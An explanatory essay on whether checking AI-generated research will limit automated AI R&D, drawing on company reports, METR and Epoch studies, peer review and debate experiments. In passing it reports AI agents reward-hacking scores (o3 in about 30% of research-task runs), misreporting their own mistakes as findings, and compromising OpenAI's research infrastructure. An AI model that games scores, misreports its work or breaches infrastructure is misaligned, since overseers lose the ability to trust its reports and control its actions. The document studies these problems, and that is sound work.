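# Will checking AI-generated research limit the automation of AI research and development?

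## How checking can limit the speed of AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, such as collecting training data and inventing and testing new training methods. AI systems now do much of this work. At Anthropic, a leading AI company, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of newly merged code as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Research agents, which are AI systems that carry out a research task over many steps, also design and run experiments.

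The idea of AI that improves AI dates back to at least 1964, when I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would follow the first machine smarter than people. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop where AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts broadly agreed that something like this was possible but disagreed widely about how likely it was.

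Since then the evaluation group METR has tried to measure the effect at one company. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and in November 2026 published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate is loose. It runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 once the analysis takes in models from other companies. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a naive extrapolation arrives within a year at superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in every domain.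 (Cotra is a colleague of the METR team but took no part in the assessment.)

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A bottleneck is a step that limits the speed of the whole process, so speeding up the other steps gains little. Outsiders cannot evaluate METR's finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

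One possible limit on the speed of AI research is checking, or verification, which means establishing whether a piece of code, an experiment, a proof or a paper is correct and shows what its author thinks it shows. If agents produce a hundred results overnight, a person or a machine still has to find out which are right and worth building on. If that takes as long as it always has, AI can improve itself only as fast as the checking allows.

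### One project, step by step

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project that its AI agents ran largely on their own. People chose the research question, which was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This stands in for a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Checking this choice means judging whether the question matters, whether earlier work already answers it, and whether any possible result would change what anyone does next, and no automatic test covers these judgments.

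The reviewer next checks the design. The project scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. A method that closed half the gap scored 50%. People wrote this scoring rule, and the agents designed the individual experiments within it. The reviewer looks for unfair comparisons and for test questions that have leaked into the training data, and above all asks whether the score measures what people want to know.

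Code is easier to check, because automatic tests show within minutes whether a function returns the right output. But the worse bugs don't cause a crash. A script that loads the wrong data file, for example, runs to the end and prints a plausible number. During a training run, someone also has to watch the logs for failed machines and training that has gone off course. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and classed this monitoring as repetitive, time-consuming and among the easier tasks to automate.

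Someone then has to interpret the results. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. Comparing the scores is easy, but it takes expertise to judge whether the agents had found a better way to supervise strong models or only a method that suited these particular models and this score.

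The result did not transfer cleanly to models at production scale, which mattered for the last step, deciding what to build on. Someone had to try the method on bigger models to discover this, because rereading the code would not have revealed it. Anthropic says people's only meaningful role in the project was setting the direction, but every score the agents earned depended on a rule that people had written.

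### Three kinds of check

The checks in a project like this one test whether the code runs correctly, whether the experiment supports the conclusion, and whether the result is important enough to act on. These three checks take vastly different amounts of effort.

A machine can do most of the checking of code immediately by running it against tests. Owen placed debugging among the easier tasks to automate, partly because people can easily verify a fix and so can tolerate an unreliable assistant. But tests catch only the problems their writers thought of, and an agent can sometimes pass a test without doing what the writers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

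Checking whether an experiment supports its conclusion is also partly mechanical. A machine can rerun the code, vary the random seed (the number that fixes a program's chance choices) and see whether the result holds. AI systems have become good at this. Anthropic reports that success on CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

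Even a result that is identical on every rerun may not support the claim. The researchers may have compared their method with a weak rival, or reported the one good run out of fifty. Spotting such problems takes an expert in the field and the right records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research. The developers of 83% of the systems had released code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution logs that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run, and only 38% described any method for checking that a finding was new. The sample is small, and the novelty figure is less reliable than the figure for seeds and logs, because the people classifying the systems agreed less often about novelty than about released files.

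Even an expert with full records cannot verify some conclusions without running a larger experiment. For example, an expert would have needed one to find out that the supervision method would not carry over to production models.

Judging importance is the hardest check to hand over to AI. Ding and colleagues rank the available signals, with formal proof checkers, which accept a proof only if every step follows, at the top. Executable tests and physical experiments rank lower, and human judgment and a model's own opinion are near the bottom. Judgments of importance mostly rely on these lower-ranked signals. They may not take many hours. Owen found that researchers spend relatively little dedicated time on high-level planning, but that it is crucial to how productive a project is.

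### Verifier's law

How easily work can be checked may also determine which work AI masters first. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) starts from tasks that are hard to do but easy to check, such as a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to verify. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Some claims are much easier to make than to test. Anyone can make up a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

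Wei, an AI researcher, then states the law: the more easily people or machines can check the results of a task, the more easily developers can train AI to do it. This is because reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts and strengthens whatever led to the good ones, needs a score for each attempt. Wei gives five conditions for a good score. People must agree on what counts as a good solution (objective truth). Checking a solution must take seconds (fast), and it must be possible to check many at the same time (scalable). The check must track real quality closely (low noise). Finally, it should rank a good solution above a mediocre one instead of only giving a pass or fail (continuous reward).

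Wei infers from this that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, and that its abilities will have a "jagged edge", meaning that AI will be much better at work that is easy to check than at other work. If so, AI will automate the easily checked parts of research first.

Anthropic has an in-house test that comes close to meeting all five conditions. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it does not measure how much faster real training has become. Choosing a research question meets hardly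 any of the conditions, because experts disagree about what a good question is and it may take a long time to learn whether a question was a good one.

Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the checking work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or a thorough set of tests for a program. The scoring rule in Anthropic's supervision project did this for an open-ended research question by giving agents a score they could work to increase.

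Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) partly tests the law. The research group fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted later data. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: a broad index of capabilities, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Progress on these three has been roughly two to three times faster among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, than among earlier models. All three rely on programming and mathematics, where a machine can confirm a correct answer, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to verify.

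The pattern fits verifier's law but doesn't establish it, because Epoch AI had no measure of hard-to-check work for comparison. Its fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration, even though it is also scored automatically. Models taking WeirdML get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Easy checking seems to make fast progress possible, but companies still have to train models for the task.

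METR has since provided some of the missing comparison. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored and considered useless. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the same models were stronger at coding, where progress has continued to be exponential.

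Data from inside companies also show a gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The difficulty of checking explains at most part of this gap, because everyday research also involves vague instructions and missing context.

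AI has also improved at open-ended work. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, although a Claude model graded the work.

### Amdahl's law

If AI speeds up the easily checked steps first, the slow steps that remain take up more and more of the total time. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, puts a number on the effect. It gives the speedup of a whole process when only some of its parts get faster:

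speedup = total time before ÷ total time after

If a project takes 100 days, 20 of them spent on checking, and AI makes everything else 10 times faster, the other 80 days shrink to 8. Checking still takes 20 days, so the project takes 28 days, a speedup of about 3.6 times. Checking now takes up 71% of the project, up from 20%. If AI made everything else 100 times faster, the project would take 20.8 days, a speedup of only 4.8 times. Even if the other work took no time, the 20 days of checking would limit the speedup to 5 times.

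The result changes a good deal if the checking itself changes:

| What happens to checking | Checking | Everything else | Total | Speedup | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It takes as long as before | 20 days | 8 days | 28 days | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| AI halves it | 10 days | 8 days | 18 days | 5.6 times | 10 times |
| Each result needs 50% more | 30 days | 8 days | 38 days | 2.6 times | 3.3 times |

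In this example, halving the checking on top of the tenfold gain does more for the project than making all the other work instantaneous.

The work of checking AI-generated research could plausibly grow or shrink. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people's work could shift toward verifying that AI has designed and run experiments correctly. That work could grow because AI-made errors may be harder to notice, and researchers who stop working hands-on could lose the detailed knowledge they need to find them. But agents also leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and AI may speed up the building of better checking tools.

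The example assumes one project with a fixed amount to check, but a company with faster agents will probably run more experiments and so have more to check. Liang (2026) models this case in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, assuming that some fraction of the decisions in any task is new to the AI system and needs human judgment, and that the effort of specifying, verifying and correcting the work grows with the size of the task. Under those assumptions, human effort either grows in proportion to the task or stays constant, with no rate in between. The model is simplified and its conclusion depends on its assumptions, but Anthropic has found that human code review became a bottleneck as the company produced more code.

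Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps carried out one after another. In practice, a team can start the next experiment while someone is still checking the last, and it can also skip checks. The calculated speedup is 5.6 times whether AI halves the checking time or people leave half of the checking undone, but skipping checks lets through wrong results that later work then relies on.

Toner and colleagues describe three alternatives to the Amdahl picture that came up at their workshop. In the first, AI soon overcomes each bottleneck and progress explodes. In the second, automation spreads, but each round of research yields too little for progress to keep compounding. In the third, people keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. The participants could not settle which picture was right. Toner and colleagues doubt that early evidence will settle it either,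 because a bottleneck that nobody has seen yet may not exist or may not have started to slow progress.

There are three competing answers. One is that human checking will limit the speed of research, because AI agents produce results faster than people can check which are correct. Another is that AI will take over the checking, as it has taken over much of the coding, and the limit will move or disappear. The third is that something else will run short first. This could be computing power, if extra research labor cannot replace it (economists call this complementarity), or research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort.

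## The case that human checking will set the pace

Anthropic says human code review "has become a new bottleneck", which it treats as a case of Amdahl's law. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it while the engineer directed and reviewed. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity, so the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers have to read the extra lines either way.

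Anthropic expects the problem to grow. Once Claude's code is as good as an engineer's, it expects people to stop writing code and only review it. If they can't review as fast as Claude writes, review will limit AI development as a whole. Employees working with the newest models also come up with far more projects and tools than the company can pursue. Anthropic doesn't report how long changes wait for review, so it is hard to judge how serious the bottleneck is, though the engineers still merged eight times as much code.

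Google DeepMind interviewed ten researchers and engineers for *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Scientists are already noticing this wave. In a survey by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and that they spent most of that time on more research. Nearly half of the 637 researchers surveyed also had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as Gamble (2026) notes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. A chemist's backlog may be waiting for laboratory time, which matters much less in AI research because most experiments run on computers. But AI researchers may well also spend the time they save on more research, producing more results that someone has to check.

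Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that people will keep the work that is hard to specify. Before an agent can take over a task, someone has to say what would count as success, and in open-ended research this often becomes clear only along the way. The person who works it out is usually also the one who can tell whether a result is good enough. In Asterisk's debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argued more broadly that the external world limits how fast AI can progress. He said it would count against this view if, for example, AI systems could apply what they learn in games to more open-ended tasks.

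Narayanan and Kapoor also think this division of work is good for control, since people who set the tasks and judge the results can stop a system that misbehaves. Stopping delays research, as OpenAI found in 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it added security restrictions for its Astra model, and the computing power going to Astra-class experiments fell by a further 59% in a week. The restrictions slowed that line of research, but work on other models absorbed about 85% of the computing power it lost, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on AI use in its own research.

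The argument from control gives companies a reason to keep people checking research even where AI could do the checking. But a company that does this by choice can stop, and it will be tempted to if it fears falling behind its rivals.

### Delegated research at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If, for illustration, checking took a tenth as long as the agents' running time, it would fill more than half of a researcher's day. But running time is only a rough guide to how much there is to check, because an agent may spend hours on something that a person can confirm at a glance.

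The agents are getting better at completing tasks on their own. A follow-up report from OpenAI in November estimated that they needed no human help to complete 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so improvements in the models may account for only part of the rise.

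Agents succeed at 46% of the shorter tasks, so a researcher who delegates ten can expect four or five to be completed. Unless the agents reliably report their own failures, the researcher has to check all ten to find out which ones. As agents improve, researchers will therefore spend less time fixing work well before they spend less time checking it. Checking will take less time once researchers trust the agents enough to check only a sample, and a 46% success rate is far too low for that.

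According to the September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded over the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI measured success with an AI classifier and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those are presumably the hardest to check, so the published rates may overstate how well the agents perform.

Success also depends on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Ease of checking doesn't explain this gap very well, because engineers can test that code.

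Researchers told OpenAI that the agents still needed close oversight because of bad code and faulty analysis. They also criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", The Rundown AI reports. Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the agents. People who spent their days checking bad output would be unlikely to make that trade, so for now the agents seem to save more time than they take up.

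### Code and its reviewers

Software developers have faced this problem longest. They recorded about one billion code changes in 2025 on GitHub, the website where most of the world's developers keep their code. By mid-2026 they were recording 275 million a week, or roughly 14 billion a year, according to Anthropic. The number of reviewers has not grown fourteenfold, and Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, calls reviewing the next bottleneck.

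Automatic tests can do some of the checking, but METR found in 2026 that maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass an automatic benchmark. Passing the tests isn't enough for a maintainer, who has to maintain the code for years and needs other people to be able to understand it and build on it. Someone therefore still has to read every change that passes to find the acceptable ones.

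Maintainers reject many human-written changes too, so not every rejection can be attributed to AI. The gap in quality between AI-written and human-written code may also have narrowed. In late 2025, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues', but by May 2026 they thought it was about as good.

The same imbalance exists in software security. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic program for finding vulnerabilities in important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic says the limit on cyber defense has moved from finding flaws to patching them fast enough.

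When there is too much to check, people often check less. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (Eisty, 2026) analyzed 527 accounts from researchers who write code, most of them at American universities, each describing one task they had done with AI. More than half mentioned running the code to see whether it worked, but few had used automated tests or asked another person to review it. Researchers who trusted the tool and themselves more were also more confident in their checking, regardless of which checks they had made. The accounts date from 2025 and describe academic work, where a scientist often codes alone. They suggest that a shortage of checking won't necessarily slow research down, because people may skip it.

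When AI-written contributions pour into a volunteer project, its maintainers can't hire more reviewers, so they can let the queue grow, lower their standards or turn people away. In *LLMs and the work of science*, Bresnahan (2026) describes developers' current arguments about testing, oversight and penalties for low-quality submissions, but he points out that these arguments don't show how common any practice is.

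An AI company has more options. It can pay for more review, move people between teams and decide that minor changes don't need a human reader. Anthropic already has Claude read every proposed change. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI researchers' contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because of new hires and transfers. Agents have also freed up some experts' time. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, and one team stopped as attendance fell.

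Hiring more reviewers doesn't clear a backlog right away, because new hires need time to learn a codebase before they are much use. Still, a backlog on a volunteer project is weak evidence that a company with billions of dollars at stake will put up with one.

### Papers and peer review

Scientific publishing also relies on volunteers, and its checking was unreliable before AI-written papers arrived. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that submissions to AI conferences have grown exponentially and that reviewers often lack expertise in the papers they receive. NeurIPS, one of the leading conferences, asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, it had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second run of the process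 would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

AI makes this harder because reviewers can no longer rely on clumsy writing to spot some weak papers. Anna Wexler argued in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 that fluent prose can now hide poor reasoning or thin evidence, and that overwhelmed reviewers are turning to AI too. Bresnahan, who summarizes the essay, shares the worry but thinks readers can learn very little about the quality of research from AI involvement alone. He would ask what the researchers tested and whether others can reproduce it. Answering those questions takes a reviewer longer than noticing bad prose.

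Noisy peer review is also why people disagree about the papers by AI systems that have passed review. The Japanese company Sakana AI built the AI Scientist-v2, which generates ideas, runs experiments and writes them up. In 2025, three of its manuscripts went to reviewers at a workshop of ICLR, another major AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The company Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language research, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

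Kirgis and colleagues doubt that such acceptances show much. Generating a paper takes little effort, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. The number of Sakana's submissions is public, which weakens this objection, but three submissions are still a small sample from a noisy process. A workshop reviewer with a few hours may also be unable to tell whether a finding is correct, new and useful. The acceptance shows that the paper looked good enough to its reviewers, but it is disputed whether their approval is meaningful evidence of the paper's quality.

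Mathematics is among the easiest kinds of research to check, but even there checking has lagged behind AI's output. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. More fixes followed later that month. A silent bug in an AI experiment could take much longer to find than the sign error did.

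### Two research questions, graded by the people who had answered them

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a better test than peer review, so they ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They took two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public, gave AI agents the central question of each, and asked the papers' authors to grade the agents' work. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions.

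One paper, partly from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the structure of the personas that language models take on and how well people can control them. The other, led by Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ from what these models were built for. The original authors wrote the questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought were big enough.

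Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, separate credits for running experiments, its own computer and full web access. It could also delegate work to other agents and consult AI reviewers. The human organizers fixed a software fault, granted the extension and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no help with the research.

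Both papers failed. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1. David Africa, who graded the first, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". Nguyen objected that the agent concluded no useful signal existed after trying a few without success. Before the experiment, a dozen of the study's coauthors gave a median probability of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak accept.

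The agents handled the engineering much better than the coauthors had expected. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven coauthors who answered the question had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with.

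The agents struggled when an idea didn't work at once. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial data, then spent the rest of its time on a paper about why the problem had no solution. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

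One AI reviewer raised many of the faults that the human experts later raised, including the hand-picked examples. It was a separate agent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, and over fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and mostly returned a "weak reject" where the experts saw a clear reject. The research agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both research agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

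The AI reviews might therefore help a person decide which papers to read. The experiment can't show whether they would, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's agent software. It used better data but spent its $3,000 in just over two days and also failed to make a novel contribution. Three runs on two questions are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities in frontier AI research Anthropic had deliberately limited. Kapoor and Narayanan are on the team, which discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team published the reviews so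 that others can judge, along with logs and files for the paper that has since become public.

The study supports their view that people keep the hard-to-specify work, at least with mid-2026 models. It also gives an idea of how long such work takes to check. Grading a paper in this depth took an expert days, which is why the team could study only two. It took that long partly because of the writing, which Nguyen said made it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important". The agents' work would be quicker to check if they wrote more clearly, even if the research were no better.

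An AI company can avoid some of this work because it doesn't need a publishable paper. If a change makes training faster or a model more accurate, the company can measure the gain and adopt the change, even if the agent explains it badly. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The error count showed that the fixes had worked as a group, but it wouldn't have revealed any new faults they caused elsewhere. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is this kind of steady improvement against a fixed score.

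Both agents gave up on ideas after tests too small to judge them, and measurement is less help with this mistake. A company that trusted those tests would drop the ideas and see no change in its scores, so it would need a researcher who knew the field to look at the tests and ask for bigger ones.

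## The case that AI can do the checking, and where its checks fail

In 2022 OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* set out a plan for AI to take over more and more of the company's alignment research (the work of getting AI to do what people intend) and to help people check it. OpenAI knew of no solution that would keep working however capable AI became, and aimed instead to build a system that could make faster and better progress on the problem than people can. Researchers would then spend more time reviewing the system's work and less doing their own. This helps only if reviewing research takes less effort than doing it, and OpenAI believed that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it", especially with help from AI.

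In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team at the time, argued that checking work is easier than producing it, as a general principle in many fields. A referee may need only an afternoon to read a paper that took a year to write, and many mathematicians can follow proofs they would never have found. If AI assistants also point out flaws, people's ability to check AI's work could grow along with AI's ability to produce it.

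The main objection is that a flawed paper may read just like a sound one. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* accepts that AI research assistants would be useful but says that alignment research is currently difficult to evaluate.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of AI models on Epoch AI's own work. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who opened the failed runs could probably have found the mistake in minutes, but a reader who saw only a result in the write-up would have needed a reason to open them.

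In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, Superalignment, to solve the core technical problems within four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Leike moved to Anthropic. Work on the approach has continued, although OpenAI's researchers still have to oversee their agents closely. So far, AI has taken over the work of producing research faster than the work of evaluating it.

### Where machine checking works

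Anthropic studied past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that its automated code reviewer, a Claude model, would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. That is a good result, because skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs. But the reviewer would have missed the rest, and a study of past incidents can't show how many false alarms it raises, each of which a person has to read and dismiss.

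Claude also reviews some projects before anyone writes the code. One of Anthropic's first automated security tools read a project's design document, compared it with a public catalogue of attackers' methods and suggested fixes. The company later connected the tool to Anthropic's policies and past decisions. Checking a design against definite references like these is easier than judging whether the design is a good idea.

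Automatic scoring worked well in Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, where AI agents far outscored two human researchers. The agents could test many ideas because a machine scored each one against correct answers. But people who supervise systems more capable than themselves often won't have the correct answers. Researchers can therefore use the score to compare supervision methods in advance, but they can't use it to check whether a method is working once they rely on it.

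Formal proof checkers come closest to what OpenAI hoped for. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a person or an AI system writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small program then checks whether every line follows from the axioms and earlier results. If it accepts the proof, nobody has to trust the author or even understand the argument.

People still have to confirm that the formal theorem matches what they meant. Lean's natural numbers, for example, have no negatives, so 3 minus 5 comes out as 0. Someone who forgets this can state a slightly different theorem from the one they intended, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it. Reading the statement and its definitions usually takes much less work than reading the proof, so evaluating the result is far easier than producing it here.

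Most AI research has no such statement. A programmer can specify what it means to sort a list and prove that a program does it, but nobody has a formal definition of honesty that would let Lean check whether a training method makes a model more honest.

### When agents game the score

An automatic score is useful only if agents don't cheat to get it. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had reward-hacked in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of runs on a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR suggested this was partly because the model could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. These rates come from an older model and vary greatly by task, so they are a poor guide to how often current agents cheat.

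Even the lower rate, 0.7%, could cause trouble. Suppose a company runs 1,000 attempts at a problem and keeps the ten with the highest scores. Seven of the attempts would involve cheating, and if cheating scores higher than honest work, the company would keep all seven. It would then have to check how the agents got their best scores, which is the kind of checking the score was supposed to make unnecessary.

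A second model can read the agents' logs and flag suspicious runs for a person to check. That person would have much less to read, provided the second model doesn't miss the same problems as the tests.

### Work without a score

Models keep improving quickly at work that a machine can score. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and considered it a substantial step up on such tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D.

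Both of METR's judgment tasks are forms of checking. Designing an evaluation means deciding how to test a model, and grading an argument means deciding whether its conclusion follows. Models did poorly at both, but they are improving. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. However, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, so an evaluation can apparently clear that bar without being useful.

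METR (2026) saw a related weakness in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. METR gave the model an open-ended research task in June, and it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. A model that picks the wrong measure can do every later step correctly and still produce a worthless result.

Researchers can measure how well models judge arguments, but this takes a lot of expert time. For *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected 1,461 arguments against 560 positions in fields such as decision theory, philosophy and AI risk. Experts rated each argument against a detailed rubric. For about 50 of the arguments, four to six people made independent ratings and then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. METR (2026) used this dataset in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5.

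A model's score on the dataset is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' ratings, multiplied by 100, as Epoch AI explains. Experts disagree with one another, so even an excellent judge would score only about 85. Cooper and colleagues combine this score with two others, one of which tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't rate two claims as more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. A machine can catch this kind of error without being given the right answers.

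In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the combined index, for which Cooper and colleagues put the practical maximum at about 91. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and the researchers roughly estimated that models would start to reach the ceiling for judging arguments in about a year. That would be real progress, but Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments, so a model at the ceiling would agree with a very small group of experts, who could still be wrong about, say, the risks from advanced AI.

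Models also have trouble judging their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better work by people. If a company let such a model choose between the model's own experiment and an employee's, the company would sometimes lose the better experiment without any error message.

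Checking can become unnecessary once a model is reliable enough. In the October test, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. For the other tasks, a person still had to find and fix each mistake. A bad chart is easy to spot, which probably made chart-making easier to hand over than experiment design.

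### Debate as a way to check

Researchers have worked for years on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people judge AI work they couldn't judge unaided. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question that is too hard or too long for a person to work through alone. Each system responds to the other's case and points to what it considers the weakest step, and the person then decides which is right.

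Suppose one AI system argues that a new training method works, and the other objects that the researchers compared it with a badly tuned rival method. The judge can then check the rival method's settings instead of rereading the whole project. Supporters of debate hope that false claims are harder to defend than to expose, because the honest side needs to find only one flaw that the judge can confirm.

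Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read a story and the judges could not. Human judges answered 88% of questions about the story correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. These are large gains, but the debaters could prove a point by quoting a passage from the story. Debaters may have no such passage to quote when they disagree about whether an experiment measures the right thing.

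Debate may also work less well when the AI is much more capable than its judge. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studied four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. The stronger system was rated 400 Elo points higher, a gap that in chess would give the stronger player about 91% of the points on average. Oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time in each of the other games. Success fell further as the gap widened.

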